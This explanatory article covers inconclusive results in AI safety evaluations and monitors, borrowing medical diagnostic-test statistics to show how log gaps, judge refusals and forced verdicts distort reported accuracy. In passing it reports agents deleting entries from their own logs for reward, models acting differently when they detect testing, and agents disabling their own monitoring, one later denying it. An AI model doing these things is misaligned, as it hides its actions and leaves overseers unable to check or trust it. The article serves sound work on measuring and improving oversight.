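# Inconclusive results in AI safety evaluations and monitoring

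## Why a test may need a third answer

Developers and regulators use two kinds of check to find out whether an AI system behaves safely. An evaluation is a planned test of a system's capabilities or behaviour, usually made up of many runs. A monitor is a program, model or person that judges a system's actions, either as they happen or later from logs. An evaluation usually answers whether the system can do something dangerous, and a monitor usually answers whether an action was safe. A result is inconclusive when it supports neither a yes nor a no.

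Suppose an AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools, is working through a queue of jobs on a company's servers. A monitor reads the log after each run and must label the run safe or unsafe. During one run, the program that forwards the log lines crashes and restarts forty seconds later. The lines before and after the gap look ordinary, but the agent kept working during it, and nobody can say how many actions it took or what they did. If the monitor labels the run safe, the label covers forty seconds for which it had no records, but its only reason to label the run unsafe would be a crash in another piece of software.

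The example is invented, but such gaps are common. Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, call missing or detached logs a structural feature of realistic deployments. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, shut down two log-forwarding programs partway through a test run and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. With every component at its default settings, records went missing. The usual protections for logs do not reveal these gaps. In a hash chain, for example, each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before, which exposes later changes to an entry but not the absence of an entry that was never written. Inspecting the servers afterwards helps only in part, because about 40 percent of the agents' actions in Theodoro's tasks, which included many corrections and deletions of earlier work, left no trace in the final state.

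The loss can matter more for an agent than for ordinary software. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (2026) describes an agent that reserves capacity in a partner's network and then changes its plan. If no record shows that the agent released the reservation, the operator cannot tell whether anything needs undoing.

An inconclusive result raises two separate questions. The first is whether to report "cannot determine" as its own outcome, with its own count in the published results, or to use a rule that converts it to "safe" or "unsafe". The second is what to do next with the agent, action or model concerned. For example, a company could publish every inconclusive run and still let all of those agents continue, or it could stop every such agent and never disclose how many there were.

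Theodoro's results show why the first question matters. The study tested a method for estimating how many actions were missing from the logs, and it excluded 23 of 300 planned runs because of integrity problems. The estimated range contained the true number in 269 of the remaining 277 runs, or 97 percent, so the method met the criterion Theodoro had set in advance. Theodoro also reports the result with the 23 excluded runs counted as failures, which is 269 of 300, or just under 90 percent, and changes the verdict to "not shown".

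### Who uses the results

Evaluations mostly inform decisions about whole models, such as whether to release one, to whom, and with what restrictions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the AAIMES Network of government evaluation bodies from several countries, lists developers, outside evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers among those who run evaluations. Regulators, businesses and consumers use the results to compare systems and to make decisions about deployment and oversight. The post recommends that evaluators report uncertainty, with confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, which gives a 95 percent interval of 74 to 89. That interval accounts for chance in which questions the evaluator chose, but not for questions on which the evaluator could not obtain a grade, so an evaluator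 can follow the advice on intervals and still leave out inconclusive runs.

Monitors inform smaller and faster decisions, and what they can do depends on when they run. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) separates an online gate from an offline assessor. The gate checks a proposed action before the agent carries it out, so it can prevent harm, but it has to decide quickly and without knowing what comes next. The assessor reads the log of the finished run and may have extra information about the task, so it has more evidence but can only respond to what has already happened.

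OpenAI's account of its own practice covers most of this range. *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) describes fixed evaluations for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to bring out bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds safeguards that block. Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (March 2026) reported that the company's monitor read the agents' sessions after they had ended and passed suspicious ones to human reviewers. By October the system had several layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal state), then a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response.

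The handling of unclear cases matters more when there are several layers. If each layer passes on only what it finds suspicious, a run that an early layer labels "safe" for lack of evidence never reaches the more careful layers. If the early layer labels every unclear run "unsafe", reviewers spend their hours on log crashes. Either label is a forced verdict, a positive or negative label on an inconclusive result.

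### The two-by-two table

The standard way to describe a test's accuracy has room for two answers only. Suppose a monitor judges 1,000 agent runs, all with complete logs, and investigators then go through every run in detail to establish what really happened. Their finding is the reference standard, the best available way of finding out whether the condition was really present. The condition here is that the run was unsafe. (The monitor and all its numbers are invented.)

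| | Run was unsafe | Run was safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor answers "unsafe" | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Monitor answers "safe" | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all runs in which the condition is present: 50 of 1,000, or 5 percent. Medical writers call it prevalence. Four further figures come from the same counts, and the Royal Statistical Society's *Diagnostic Tests Working Group Report* (2021) defines them in the usual way:

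- Sensitivity is the share of unsafe runs that the monitor catches: 40 of 50, or 80 percent.
- Specificity is the share of safe runs that the monitor correctly passes: 855 of 950, or 90 percent.
- The positive predictive value is the share of "unsafe" answers that are right: 40 of 135, or about 30 percent.
- The negative predictive value is the share of "safe" answers that are right: 855 of 865, or about 99 percent.

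Sensitivity and specificity come from the columns of the table and the predictive values come from the rows, so the predictive values change with the base rate. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 runs had been unsafe and the monitor worked as well as before. It would catch 8 of the 10 and wrongly flag 99 of the 990 safe runs. Only 8 of its 107 alarms, about 7 percent, would be right. Sensitivity and specificity are more stable, though the Society warns that they also vary with the setting in which a test is used. A monitor that catches 80 percent of crude sabotage may catch a much smaller share of subtle sabotage.

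The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a single result as evidence. *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009), an introduction for eye doctors, defines it as the probability of a given result when the condition is present, divided by the probability of the same result when it is absent. The invented monitor answers "unsafe" for 80 percent of unsafe runs and 10 percent of safe ones, so that answer has a likelihood ratio of 8. It answers "safe" for 20 percent of unsafe runs and 90 percent of safe ones, a ratio of about 0.22. A result with a ratio above 1 makes the condition more probable, one with a ratio below 1 makes it less probable, and one with a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the probability unchanged.

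The ratio is convenient because it works by plain multiplication once the probability is in the form of odds:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Before the monitor answers, the odds that a run is unsafe are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. An answer of "unsafe" multiplies these odds by 8, giving 8 to 19. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two, which is 8/27, or about 30 percent. This matches the 40 in 135 from the table. The alarm raises the probability about sixfold, but the run is still more likely safe than unsafe.

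### The run that does not fit

The table has no row for the run with the forty-second gap, because the monitor returned neither "unsafe" nor "safe". The run still belongs in one of the columns, since the agent either did something unsafe or did not.

If the monitor's owner leaves such runs out, none of the figures above shows the omission. Another 200 runs could have gaps in their logs, and the monitor's reported sensitivity would still be 80 percent, because that figure counts only the unsafe runs that received a verdict. If the omitted runs were the hard ones, the figure overstates the monitor's performance. If the owner assigns such runs to one of the existing rows, that row mixes answers based on evidence with answers based on a rule about missing logs.

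The table needs a third row, but the likelihood ratio can stay as it is because, as Parikh and colleagues point out, it can deal with tests that have more than two possible results. Suppose the monitor meets 100 further runs with gaps in their logs, and investigators reconstruct them from other records. If they find that 5 were unsafe and 95 safe, gaps affected 5 of all 55 unsafe runs and 95 of all 1,045 safe runs, about 9 percent in both cases. The likelihood ratio of a gap is then 1, so a gap provides no information about the agent. If 20 of the 100 were unsafe instead, gaps affected 29 percent of unsafe runs and 8 percent of safe ones. The ratio is then about 3.7, which makes a gap a modest warning sign.

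Both versions are plausible. A crash in a log forwarder may have nothing to do with what the agent was doing at the time. But Theodoro cites research in which agents deleted entries from their own logs, some when asked to and some unprompted, where deletion raised their reward. Nobody can tell which version holds for a given system without counting the runs with gaps separately. This is a strong reason to report those runs separately, whatever one then decides to do about each.

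A few tools for checking AI evaluations already allow a third answer. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) points out that two evaluations can report the same success rate even if one kept a full record of what the agent did and the other kept little more than a pass mark. It describes a program that scores how much of the needed evidence a record contains and can return "insufficient evidence". Four records that looked alike on the surface received scores from 0.458 to 0.833 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exercise was exploratory and used existing records rather than new model runs. It gives decent evidence that the third answer is practical to compute, but does not show whether it helps people make better decisions.

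### What medicine can lend

Most of the careful work on tests with a third result comes from medicine, where such results are common. For example, a swab may pick up too little material, or a home COVID-19 test may fail to show its control line. Medical statisticians have argued for decades about how to count these cases. The Royal Statistical Society, whose working group reviewed the tests that reached the market during the pandemic, calls it critical to report the number of inconclusive and missing results for both the test under study and the reference standard. It also treats the rate of void results as a sign of how suitable a test is. A test that often fails to give a result may be the wrong one to buy, even if the results it does give are accurate.

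Doctors have also long dealt with valid test results that fall between a clear positive and a clear negative. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a patient who scores 48 on an eye scan that runs from 0 to 100, where a score of 50 strongly suggests glaucoma. Calling that patient "negative" discards most of the information from the scan.

One weakness in the comparison with medical testing is that patients do not normally try to influence the test. A blood sample has the same chemistry whether or not the patient knows what the laboratory is looking for, but a language model may work out that it is being tested and act differently. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that such awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment evaluations. Medical methods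 for handling failed tests mostly assume that nobody caused the failure on purpose. That assumption needs checking with a capable agent, and doping control in sport, where some athletes tamper with samples, may be a closer parallel.

The other weakness concerns the columns of the table, which require someone to establish what was really the case. For some of the properties that matter most in AI, nobody can do that yet. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argue that testing such a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label deceptive or honest, and that they currently lack them. They find several workarounds valuable but insufficient alone. Medicine has this problem too. *Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus*, a review of a test for a disorder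 of the fluid around the brain, describes the test's main measurement in its full title as "a Biomarker in Search of a Gold Standard".

Testing a monitor only on clear cases, such as planted attacks and harmless runs, may make it look better than it is. The Royal Statistical Society warns that medical studies tend to have this problem when they compare patients known to be ill with people known to be well, because they usually leave out people whose status is uncertain.

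How much this limits the medical methods depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. Investigators can often use backups to determine whether an agent deleted a file, even when the log has a gap. But they may read every record and still not know whether the agent meant to deceive its user, in which case the reference standard is inconclusive too.

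## Different kinds of inconclusive result

Inconclusive results need different remedies. Better record-keeping would prevent a gap in a log, but it would not reveal what an agent intended.

Medical statisticians have had names for such differences since the 1980s. In *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results* (1987), Simel and colleagues divided results that are neither positive nor negative into three kinds:

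- An uninterpretable result comes from a test that fell short of the minimum standard for an adequate test, such as a cervical smear that the nurse took badly.
- An intermediate result has a likelihood ratio higher than that of a negative result and lower than that of a positive one.
- An indeterminate result has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so the condition is as probable after the test as before it.

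For the invented monitor, "unsafe" had a likelihood ratio of 8 and "safe" had one of 0.22, so any result with a ratio between those values would be intermediate. The range between the two ratios includes 1 for any test that works at all. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) therefore treats indeterminate results as a subset of intermediate ones.

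A laboratory's name for a result may not match these definitions. Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett's *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature* uses the example of a lung scan for blood clots with four possible grades, including "intermediate probability". In the study it uses, 105 of 251 patients with a clot received that grade, as did 217 of 630 patients without one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.2. A patient with a 70 percent chance of a clot before the scan has a 74 percent chance after it, so the grade is very nearly indeterminate. The "low probability" grade has a ratio of 0.36 and would lower the same patient's chance to 46 percent, so it is a good example of an intermediate result.

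Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, found that medical papers often use "uninterpretable", "intermediate" and "indeterminate" interchangeably. They proposed a simpler division. An inconclusive result is invalid if the test did not work, and valid if the test worked but its answer is not clearly positive or negative. Uninterpretable results are invalid, while intermediate and indeterminate results are valid. The invalid group also includes missing results, where a patient belonged in the study but nobody recorded a test result.

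Simel and colleagues put all three kinds of inconclusive result into one extra row of the results table, whereas Shinkins and colleagues keep the table for valid results and list the failures separately, with their causes. The separate list seems better for AI monitors, because log crashes are a problem with the logging software and middling scores are a problem with the monitor. The list still needs a count of how many failed runs were unsafe.

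### Repeating the test

Repeating a test can help show whether an inconclusive result is valid or invalid. If skin bacteria contaminate a urine sample, the result is invalid, and the doctor can take another sample. Shinkins and colleagues point out that a valid result should be much the same when the test is repeated, apart from random measurement error and changes in the patient.

Which part of a test to repeat depends on why the test gave no result. *Analysis of retest reliability for pregnant women undergoing cfDNA testing* covers 111 women whose blood test for chromosome disorders in the fetus had returned no result. The laboratory retested the same sample for 99 of them, nearly always because the data had fluctuated, and all 99 got a result. The other 12 gave new blood, mostly because the first sample had contained too little fetal DNA or had shown an anomaly in the sex chromosomes,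 and eight of them got a result.

AI evaluators can likewise judge the same log again or run the agent again. Judging again is enough if the judging program crashed, but if the log has a gap, only a new run can produce a full record. A new run works for an evaluation, which estimates how a model tends to behave, but not for monitoring, which is meant to find out what the agent did in the original run.

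Repeating a test can also mislead, because an invalid result may recur. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), several language models scored the answers of an AI dental hygiene coach, and one of these judges left 54 of its 8,400 scores blank, which made those results invalid. The researchers had set the judges to temperature 0, which makes a model give nearly the same output every time. When they reran the blank items on the judges they hosted themselves, the same blanks came back.

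Valid inconclusive results can also disappear on repetition. *HIV serologically indeterminate individuals* reports antibody tests for 7,681 people who each made two visits, of whom 499 had one indeterminate result and 81 had two. If indeterminate results had occurred at random, only about 14 people would have had two, so the results did tend to recur. Even so, most people who had one did not have another. Their blood may have changed between visits, which is one of the exceptions Shinkins and colleagues allow for. Repeating a test therefore gives useful evidence, but not proof, of which kind of inconclusive result one has.

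### One agent run, told several ways

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a server, and the unsafe act would be deleting a backup without permission. Small changes to this scenario produce each kind of inconclusive result.

| What happened | Kind of result | Would repeating help? |
|---|---|---|
| The log forwarder crashed while the agent was deleting files | Uninterpretable | A new run would give a full log, but not of this run |
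| The run never reached the monitor's queue | Missing | Yes, if the log survives |
| The log is complete, and the monitor's score is suggestive but below the bar for "unsafe" | Intermediate | Probably not |
| The log is complete, and the score is equally common in safe and unsafe runs | Indeterminate | Probably not |
| In a planned test, the delete command was broken, so the agent could not delete anything | Uninterpretable | Yes, after a repair |
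| A test of the agent's skill at finding hidden backups was too easy, and the agent found them all | Indeterminate about any greater skill | No, a harder test is needed |
| The judge model declined to assess the log | Uninterpretable | Perhaps, with another judge |

The two runs with complete logs could look identical. Suppose the monitor gives both a score of 50 out of 100. If scores around 50 occur in 30 percent of unsafe runs and 10 percent of safe ones, the likelihood ratio is 3, and a score of 50 raises a run's chance of being unsafe from 5 percent to about 14 percent. If such scores occur in 20 percent of both, the chance stays at 5 percent. A developer can tell which case applies only if the monitor's past scores have been checked against a reference standard.

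A perfect score on a test that is too easy shows that the model can do at least what the test demands. But if a release decision depends on a harder skill, the score is inconclusive, because models with and without that skill will both get full marks and the likelihood ratio is 1. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a related problem in hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe a score that is still rising with budget as a lower bound only.

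How to classify a refusal by the model under test also depends on the question the test is meant to answer. If the test is meant to find out whether the model can write malicious code, a refusal doesn't show whether it can, and OpenAI asks evaluators to report how many samples were compromised by refusals. In a test of whether the model's safeguards work, the same refusal is a clear and valid result.

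Refusals by the judge are easier to overlook. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a Brazilian-Portuguese language model, reports that the judge, a Claude model, refused to score two of the six safety questions in one benchmark, whatever the tested model answered. The software calculated the safety average from the other four questions, and the original report did not mention this. The developers now print the number of scored items beside each average.

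An evaluation can still produce a verdict when a record is lost. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* uses the term "interfering event" for an incident that either prevents a test result or alters it. An altered result is harder to notice because it looks like any other. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes this problem in language-model judges, which fall back on prior assumptions when the decisive evidence is missing from what they read. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that saw only a customer-support agent's goal and final answer had a false-alarm rate of 33 percent, even though the researchers had told it explicitly that being unable to see the agent's steps was no evidence of failure.

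### Finding where the fault lies

Broken tasks create a similar problem, because an automatic checker often records them as failures by the agent. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs scored as failures by five public benchmarks, which test agents that operate websites and desktop software. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including all 74 on which the models disagreed. Reviewers first decided whether the agent was at fault, and diagnosed its mistake only if it was.

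| What the review found | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent really failed | 122 |
| The agent succeeded, but the checker rejected its work | 16 |
| The task was broken | 7 |
| The evidence did not settle the matter | 5 |

One of the broken tasks asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. In another, the agent's search engine returned an error, and the agent then ran into a CAPTCHA.

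Dong and colleagues count 23 of the 150 verdicts, or 15 percent, as wrong by adding 16 checker errors to 7 broken tasks. The benchmarks forced a verdict on 12 inconclusive results, or 8 percent of the total, made up of the 7 broken tasks and 5 unsettled runs. The checker errors were not inconclusive, since the evidence showed that the agent had succeeded. Both percentages are rough, because individual reviewers called between 8 and 20 percent of verdicts wrong on the 104 runs that they all reviewed. The audit also covered only recorded failures, so it gives no estimate of undeserved passes.

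The reviewers' verdicts depended heavily on the evidence they saw. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one of the language models changed 12 of its verdicts and the other changed 13. The number of checker errors found fell from 14 to 8 for the first model and from 10 to 6 for the second. Publishing only text logs would therefore hide many of a benchmark's mistakes.

They recommend labelling every reported failure by whether the fault lay in the task or its environment, the recorded evidence, the evaluator or the agent. The same label would be useful on inconclusive results. The medical categories describe a result's value as evidence, and the location of the fault shows a developer what to repair.

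### Results that only look inconclusive

Partial or mild harm is a definite finding, not an inconclusive result. If a monitor establishes that an agent deleted one unimportant file without permission, it has found a slightly unsafe action. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, built this distinction into a system that labels training data. A language model fills in ten attributes of a user's request and a chatbot's response, such as the topic and whether the response is a refusal. Eight fixed rules then turn these attributes into one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance.

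"Partial compliance" applies when the response neither refuses nor provides anything substantial. If no rule applies, the system abstains, and the abstention has no rank. The system compares two responses to the same request and trains a chatbot to prefer the higher-ranked one. If abstention ranked in the middle, a response that the rules could not classify would beat an unjustified refusal, and the chatbot would learn from a preference with no basis. Lyu and Rahmani therefore discard pairs that include an abstention.

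Lyu and Rahmani also recorded why a label was absent. Of 481 pairs, 11 had no label because the two responses ranked equally, and 5 because no rule covered one of the responses. The ties are definite findings about both responses, but the other 5 cases result from gaps in the rules. Lyu and Rahmani counted 476 such gaps among the 5,120 possible combinations of attributes. Working through the rules shows that 384 of them involve sensitive subjects, such as gambling, that are outside the system's listed topics. More evidence about an uncovered response would not help, because there is no rule to apply to it.

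Disagreement between judges is also different from an inconclusive result, though the two often occur together. Jaeschke and colleagues report that readers of the lung scans disagreed on 25 percent of the "intermediate" ones. *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* puts both in one category. Two radiologists reread unclear scan reports and sorted them by the likelihood of appendicitis. "Indeterminate" covered likelihoods from 10 to 90 percent, as well as any report on which the two disagreed. A report that one radiologist considered clearly positive and the other clearly negative would therefore get the same label as one that both considered uncertain. An AI evaluator that merged the two in this way could not tell whether it needed better evidence or a clearer definition of "unsafe".

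A low-confidence verdict is still a verdict. The judges in *trajectory-judge* give a verdict and a separate probability that it is correct, from 0.5 (a coin flip) to 1 (certainty), so "unsafe, 0.55" is a weak positive. The monitor's owner may decide to treat it as an abstention, but someone has to choose the threshold for doing so. A monitor that judges an agent mid-run may also return "not yet decided", which later events can settle.

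Whether an agent completes its task is separate from whether it behaves safely, so *AgentS4D* (2026) does not treat task failure alone as proof of unsafe behaviour or of insufficient evidence.

The result that is hardest to distinguish from an inconclusive one is a run in which the risk never arose. Suppose the agent frees enough space by deleting temporary files and never encounters a backup. The log is complete and supports the verdict that nothing unsafe happened, but it provides almost no evidence about what the agent would have done with a backup in its way. *StructureClaw* (2026), a benchmark for structural engineering agents, separates these cases by letting a check pass, fail, be "inapplicable", or be "unavailable" because the record is incomplete. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated company, has one label, "undecidable", and asks the grader to give one of two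 reasons: a vague or contradictory rubric, or insufficient evidence. Insufficient evidence covers both poor records and situations that never existed in the simulation, so a developer who saw a high count for it would not know whether to repair the logs or rewrite the scenarios.

Labels in AI evaluation do not yet have fixed meanings. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri et al., 2026) uses "Indeterminate" for runs cut short by broken tools or other technical faults, and states that the label does not refer to uncertainty in the judge. Between 2 and 5 percent of runs received this label, depending on the model. In the medical terminology, these runs are uninterpretable, so anyone comparing rates of inconclusive results across benchmarks has to check how each benchmark defines its labels.

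### When a failed test is itself evidence

An invalid result can be evidence about the condition being tested for, as it is in prenatal screening. Norton, MacPherson and colleagues (2023), in *Obstetrical, perinatal, and genetic outcomes associated with nonreportable prenatal cell-free DNA screening*, followed 17,851 pregnancies, and in 602 of them the first blood test gave no result. The test failed in 10 of the 133 pregnancies with one of three serious chromosome disorders (7.5 percent) and in 3.3 percent of the rest, so a failed test had a likelihood ratio of about 2.25. The fetal DNA in the mother's blood comes from the placenta, and some of these disorders are associated with a small or poorly working placenta, which probably releases too little DNA for the test.

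A failed test was a stronger sign of some disorders than of others. The first test failed in 3 percent of pregnancies with Down's syndrome (trisomy 21) but in a third of those with trisomy 13, although there were only 15 pregnancies with trisomy 13. Repeating the test did not always give a correct result. Of the 10 women with affected pregnancies whose first test had failed, four took a second one. Two got no result again, one got a correct warning, and one got a false "low risk".

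Some medical researchers build this kind of information into their counting rules. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Tests Assessing Ligamentous Injury*, a review of hands-on ankle tests, counted a test as positive when pain or swelling made it impossible to perform, because doctors would suspect an injury in such a patient anyway.

An agent's log can go missing in a similar way. Stahlmann and colleagues describe three patterns of uninterpretable results, which also apply to the server example. In the first, the log forwarder crashes at random. In the second, it crashes more often in unsafe runs, perhaps because mass deletion overloads the server. In the third, it fails mostly in the unsafe runs whose logs would have looked worst, so the surviving logs from unsafe runs make the missing ones seem milder than they were. Stahlmann and colleagues warn that nobody can tell from the data alone which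 pattern holds, so someone has to find out why the results are missing.

Refusals by AI judges need the same scrutiny. In a check on 200 prompts, the language model used by Lyu and Rahmani returned a refusal or a message of support instead of usable attributes for eight. All eight were among the 22 prompts that human annotators had marked as harmful and about self-harm, so more than a third of the most sensitive group was missing. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that one judge declined a quarter of the items in one task while another, given identical prompts, declined none, and that rewording a prompt could change whether a judge answered. A refusal may therefore carry information about the subject of the prompt, the judge and the wording. The refusals in the Brazilian-Portuguese benchmark, by contrast, came regardless of the answer, so they carried no information about the models under test.

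The most awkward case is when the agent's own actions cause a log to be lost. For example, an agent might stop several programs to free up memory, including the log forwarder. This is realistic, since ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one later denied it.

The medical categories can handle such a run if they are applied separately to two questions. The first is whether the agent deleted a backup. The result is uninterpretable on that question, though it may still raise the probability that the agent did, depending on how often agents that stop the forwarder turn out to have done other damage. The second is whether the agent interfered with its monitoring, and there is good evidence that it did. Recording the whole run as "inconclusive" would hide that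 positive finding, and recording it only as "unsafe" would suggest that somebody had established what happened to the backup.

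## What medicine learned from dropping or forcing unclear results

When medical researchers calculate a test's accuracy, they must decide how to handle results that were neither positive nor negative. They can drop them, count them as positive or negative, or report them as a separate category. This choice can greatly change the published accuracy, even though the patients and the test are the same.

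### A scan for bladder cancer

Shinkins and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Blick and colleagues at a hospital clinic for people with blood in their urine. The patients had CT urography, a detailed X-ray scan of the urinary tract, and Blick and colleagues wanted to know how well it detected bladder cancer. Five scans failed for technical reasons. The failures turned out to have no connection with cancer, so the researchers reported their causes and left them out. The valid results looked like this:

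| Scan result | Cancer present | Cancer absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 130 | 1 | 131 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 101 | 111 |
| Negative | 8 | 497 | 505 |
| Total | 148 | 599 | 747 |

Statisticians call this a 3×2 table. It is the ordinary 2×2 table with the extra row that Simel and colleagues proposed in *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results*.

If an analyst drops the 111 inconclusive scans, sensitivity is 130 of 138, or 94 percent, and specificity is 497 of 498, which rounds to 100 percent. The positive predictive value is 99 percent and the negative predictive value is 98 percent. The scan looks almost perfect, but these figures leave out the 15 percent of patients whose scans were inconclusive.

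If the analyst instead counts the 111 inconclusive scans as positive, sensitivity barely changes, at 140 of 148 (95 percent). Specificity falls to 497 of 599 (83 percent), and positive predictive value falls to 140 of 242 (58 percent). Blick and colleagues were considering the scan as a replacement for flexible cystoscopy, in which a doctor looks into the bladder with a thin camera. Shinkins and colleagues prefer counting inconclusive scans as positive because missing a cancer is so dangerous that these patients would need a further examination, just like patients with positive scans.

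The same table also shows what happens if the analyst counts the inconclusive scans as negative.

| The 111 inconclusive scans | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 94% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Counted as positive | 95% | 83% | 58% | 98% |
| Counted as negative | 88% | 100% | 99% | 97% |

Counting the unclear scans as positive lowers specificity, and counting them as negative lowers sensitivity. Dropping them keeps both figures high. A doctor who had to give all 747 patients a verdict could not match both figures without some way to tell the 10 inconclusive scans with cancer from the 101 without.

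The extra row also shows that an inconclusive scan is evidence against cancer. Such scans occurred in 6.8 percent of patients with cancer and 16.9 percent of patients without, a likelihood ratio of 0.4. After an inconclusive scan, a patient's chance of cancer falls from 20 percent to 9 percent. Counting these scans as positive therefore goes against the evidence, and only the harm of missing a cancer can justify it. That may be a good reason, but the resulting predictive value of 58 percent fits none of the patients it covers. Those with a clearly positive scan had a 99 percent chance of cancer, and those with an inconclusive one had 9 percent. A doctor might send both groups for the same examination but would still want to tell them very different things beforehand.

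Some researchers drop the unclear results and publish an additional figure to make up for it. One such figure is yield, the share of all tests that end in a positive or negative verdict, here 636 of 747, or 85 percent. Another is effectiveness, the share of all tests that give a correct verdict, here 627 of 747, or 84 percent. If the analyst leaves out the unclear results, the scan appears to be right 99 percent of the time (627 of 636).

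Shinkins and colleagues worry that readers will skip yield and effectiveness, which are unfamiliar, and look only at sensitivity and specificity. Later reviews usually combine only those two as well. A single yield can also hide a difference between groups. Here, 93 percent of the patients with cancer got a conclusive result, compared with 83 percent of those without. Effectiveness depends heavily on how common the disease is. A test that came back negative for every patient in this clinic would have an effectiveness of 80 percent, only four percentage points below the scan's.

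Accuracy figures mean little without the yield, the share of results that are conclusive, because researchers can nearly always raise accuracy by declaring more results inconclusive. Landsheer (2018), in *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results*, gives the example of a middling test for iron deficiency. One method of setting thresholds lets no more than 5 percent of deficient patients fall in the negative range and no more than 5 percent of the others fall in the positive range. With this test, it left 72 percent of patients without a verdict.

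### Choosing a side for equivocal results

The inconclusive bladder scans were weak evidence against cancer, but with other tests an unclear result is evidence that the patient has the disease, as a review of measles tests shows.

Health authorities test blood samples to estimate how much of a population is protected against measles. The usual test, an enzyme immunoassay, is cheap and detects antibodies to the virus. The reference standard is slower and more expensive, and measures whether the antibodies stop the virus from infecting cells. *Comparison of measles IgG enzyme immunoassays (EIA) versus plaque reduction neutralization test* (Lutz, Hasan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies that had used both. Six studies gave enough detail to reclassify the equivocal results, which made up 2 to 30 percent of samples. Counting them as positive, instead of counting them as negative or leaving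 them out, raised sensitivity by up to 35.3 percentage points. Counting them as negative raised specificity by up to 36.5 points.

One of the studies used 210 blood samples from Kenyan infants, taken four weeks after a measles vaccination. By the reference standard, 178 infants were protected and 32 were not. The counts that Lutz and colleagues extracted for one way of reading the test can be rearranged into a 3×2 table:

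| Antibody test | Protected | Not protected |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 57 | 0 |
| Equivocal | 61 | 2 |
| Negative | 60 | 30 |

For the same 210 samples, sensitivity is 66 percent if the equivocal results count as positive, 49 percent if the analyst drops them, and 32 percent if they count as negative. Specificity changes much less, at 94, 100 and 100 percent respectively. The researchers deliberately included many samples with low antibody levels, so equivocal results were probably more common than in ordinary use.

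An equivocal result in this study had a likelihood ratio of about 5.5 in favour of protection, although that estimate rests on only two equivocal results among the unprotected infants. Counting equivocal results as positive agreed with the evidence here but contradicted it for the bladder scan. The effect of a general rule such as "when in doubt, count it as positive" therefore depends on the test.

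The purpose of the testing also matters. An authority that overestimates protection may leave people exposed to an unexpected outbreak, but if it underestimates protection, it may pay for an unnecessary vaccination campaign. Neither error is obviously safer, whereas in the cancer clinic a missed case is clearly worse than an unnecessary examination.

Of the six studies, three counted equivocal results as positive, one counted them as negative, one reported both ways and one left them out. A difference between the published sensitivities of two measles tests may therefore come from how the studies counted equivocal results rather than from the tests themselves.

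Counting unclear results as positive can also change specificity much more than sensitivity. *Diagnostic Performance of the MeMed BV Test* (2026) combines studies of a test that helps doctors distinguish bacterial from viral infections. Scores from 35 to 65 are equivocal, and counting them as positive raised sensitivity from 91 to 92 percent but lowered specificity from 92 to 82 percent. Shinkins and colleagues mention a larger change in specificity in a study of knee scans for torn cartilage. The radiologists used a five-point scale, and specificity ranged from 94 to 47 percent depending on which grades counted as a tear.

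### Counting every unclear result as an error

Some researchers have looked for a single rule that would make studies comparable. The best-known attempt concerns coronary CT angiography, a scan for narrowed arteries in the heart. Calcium deposits in an artery wall can make part of the image unreadable. According to Landsheer, 109 of 120 studies of the scan had some unreadable results, and researchers handled them in many different ways. In 20 of the studies, it was unclear how the researchers had classified patients with unreadable arteries.

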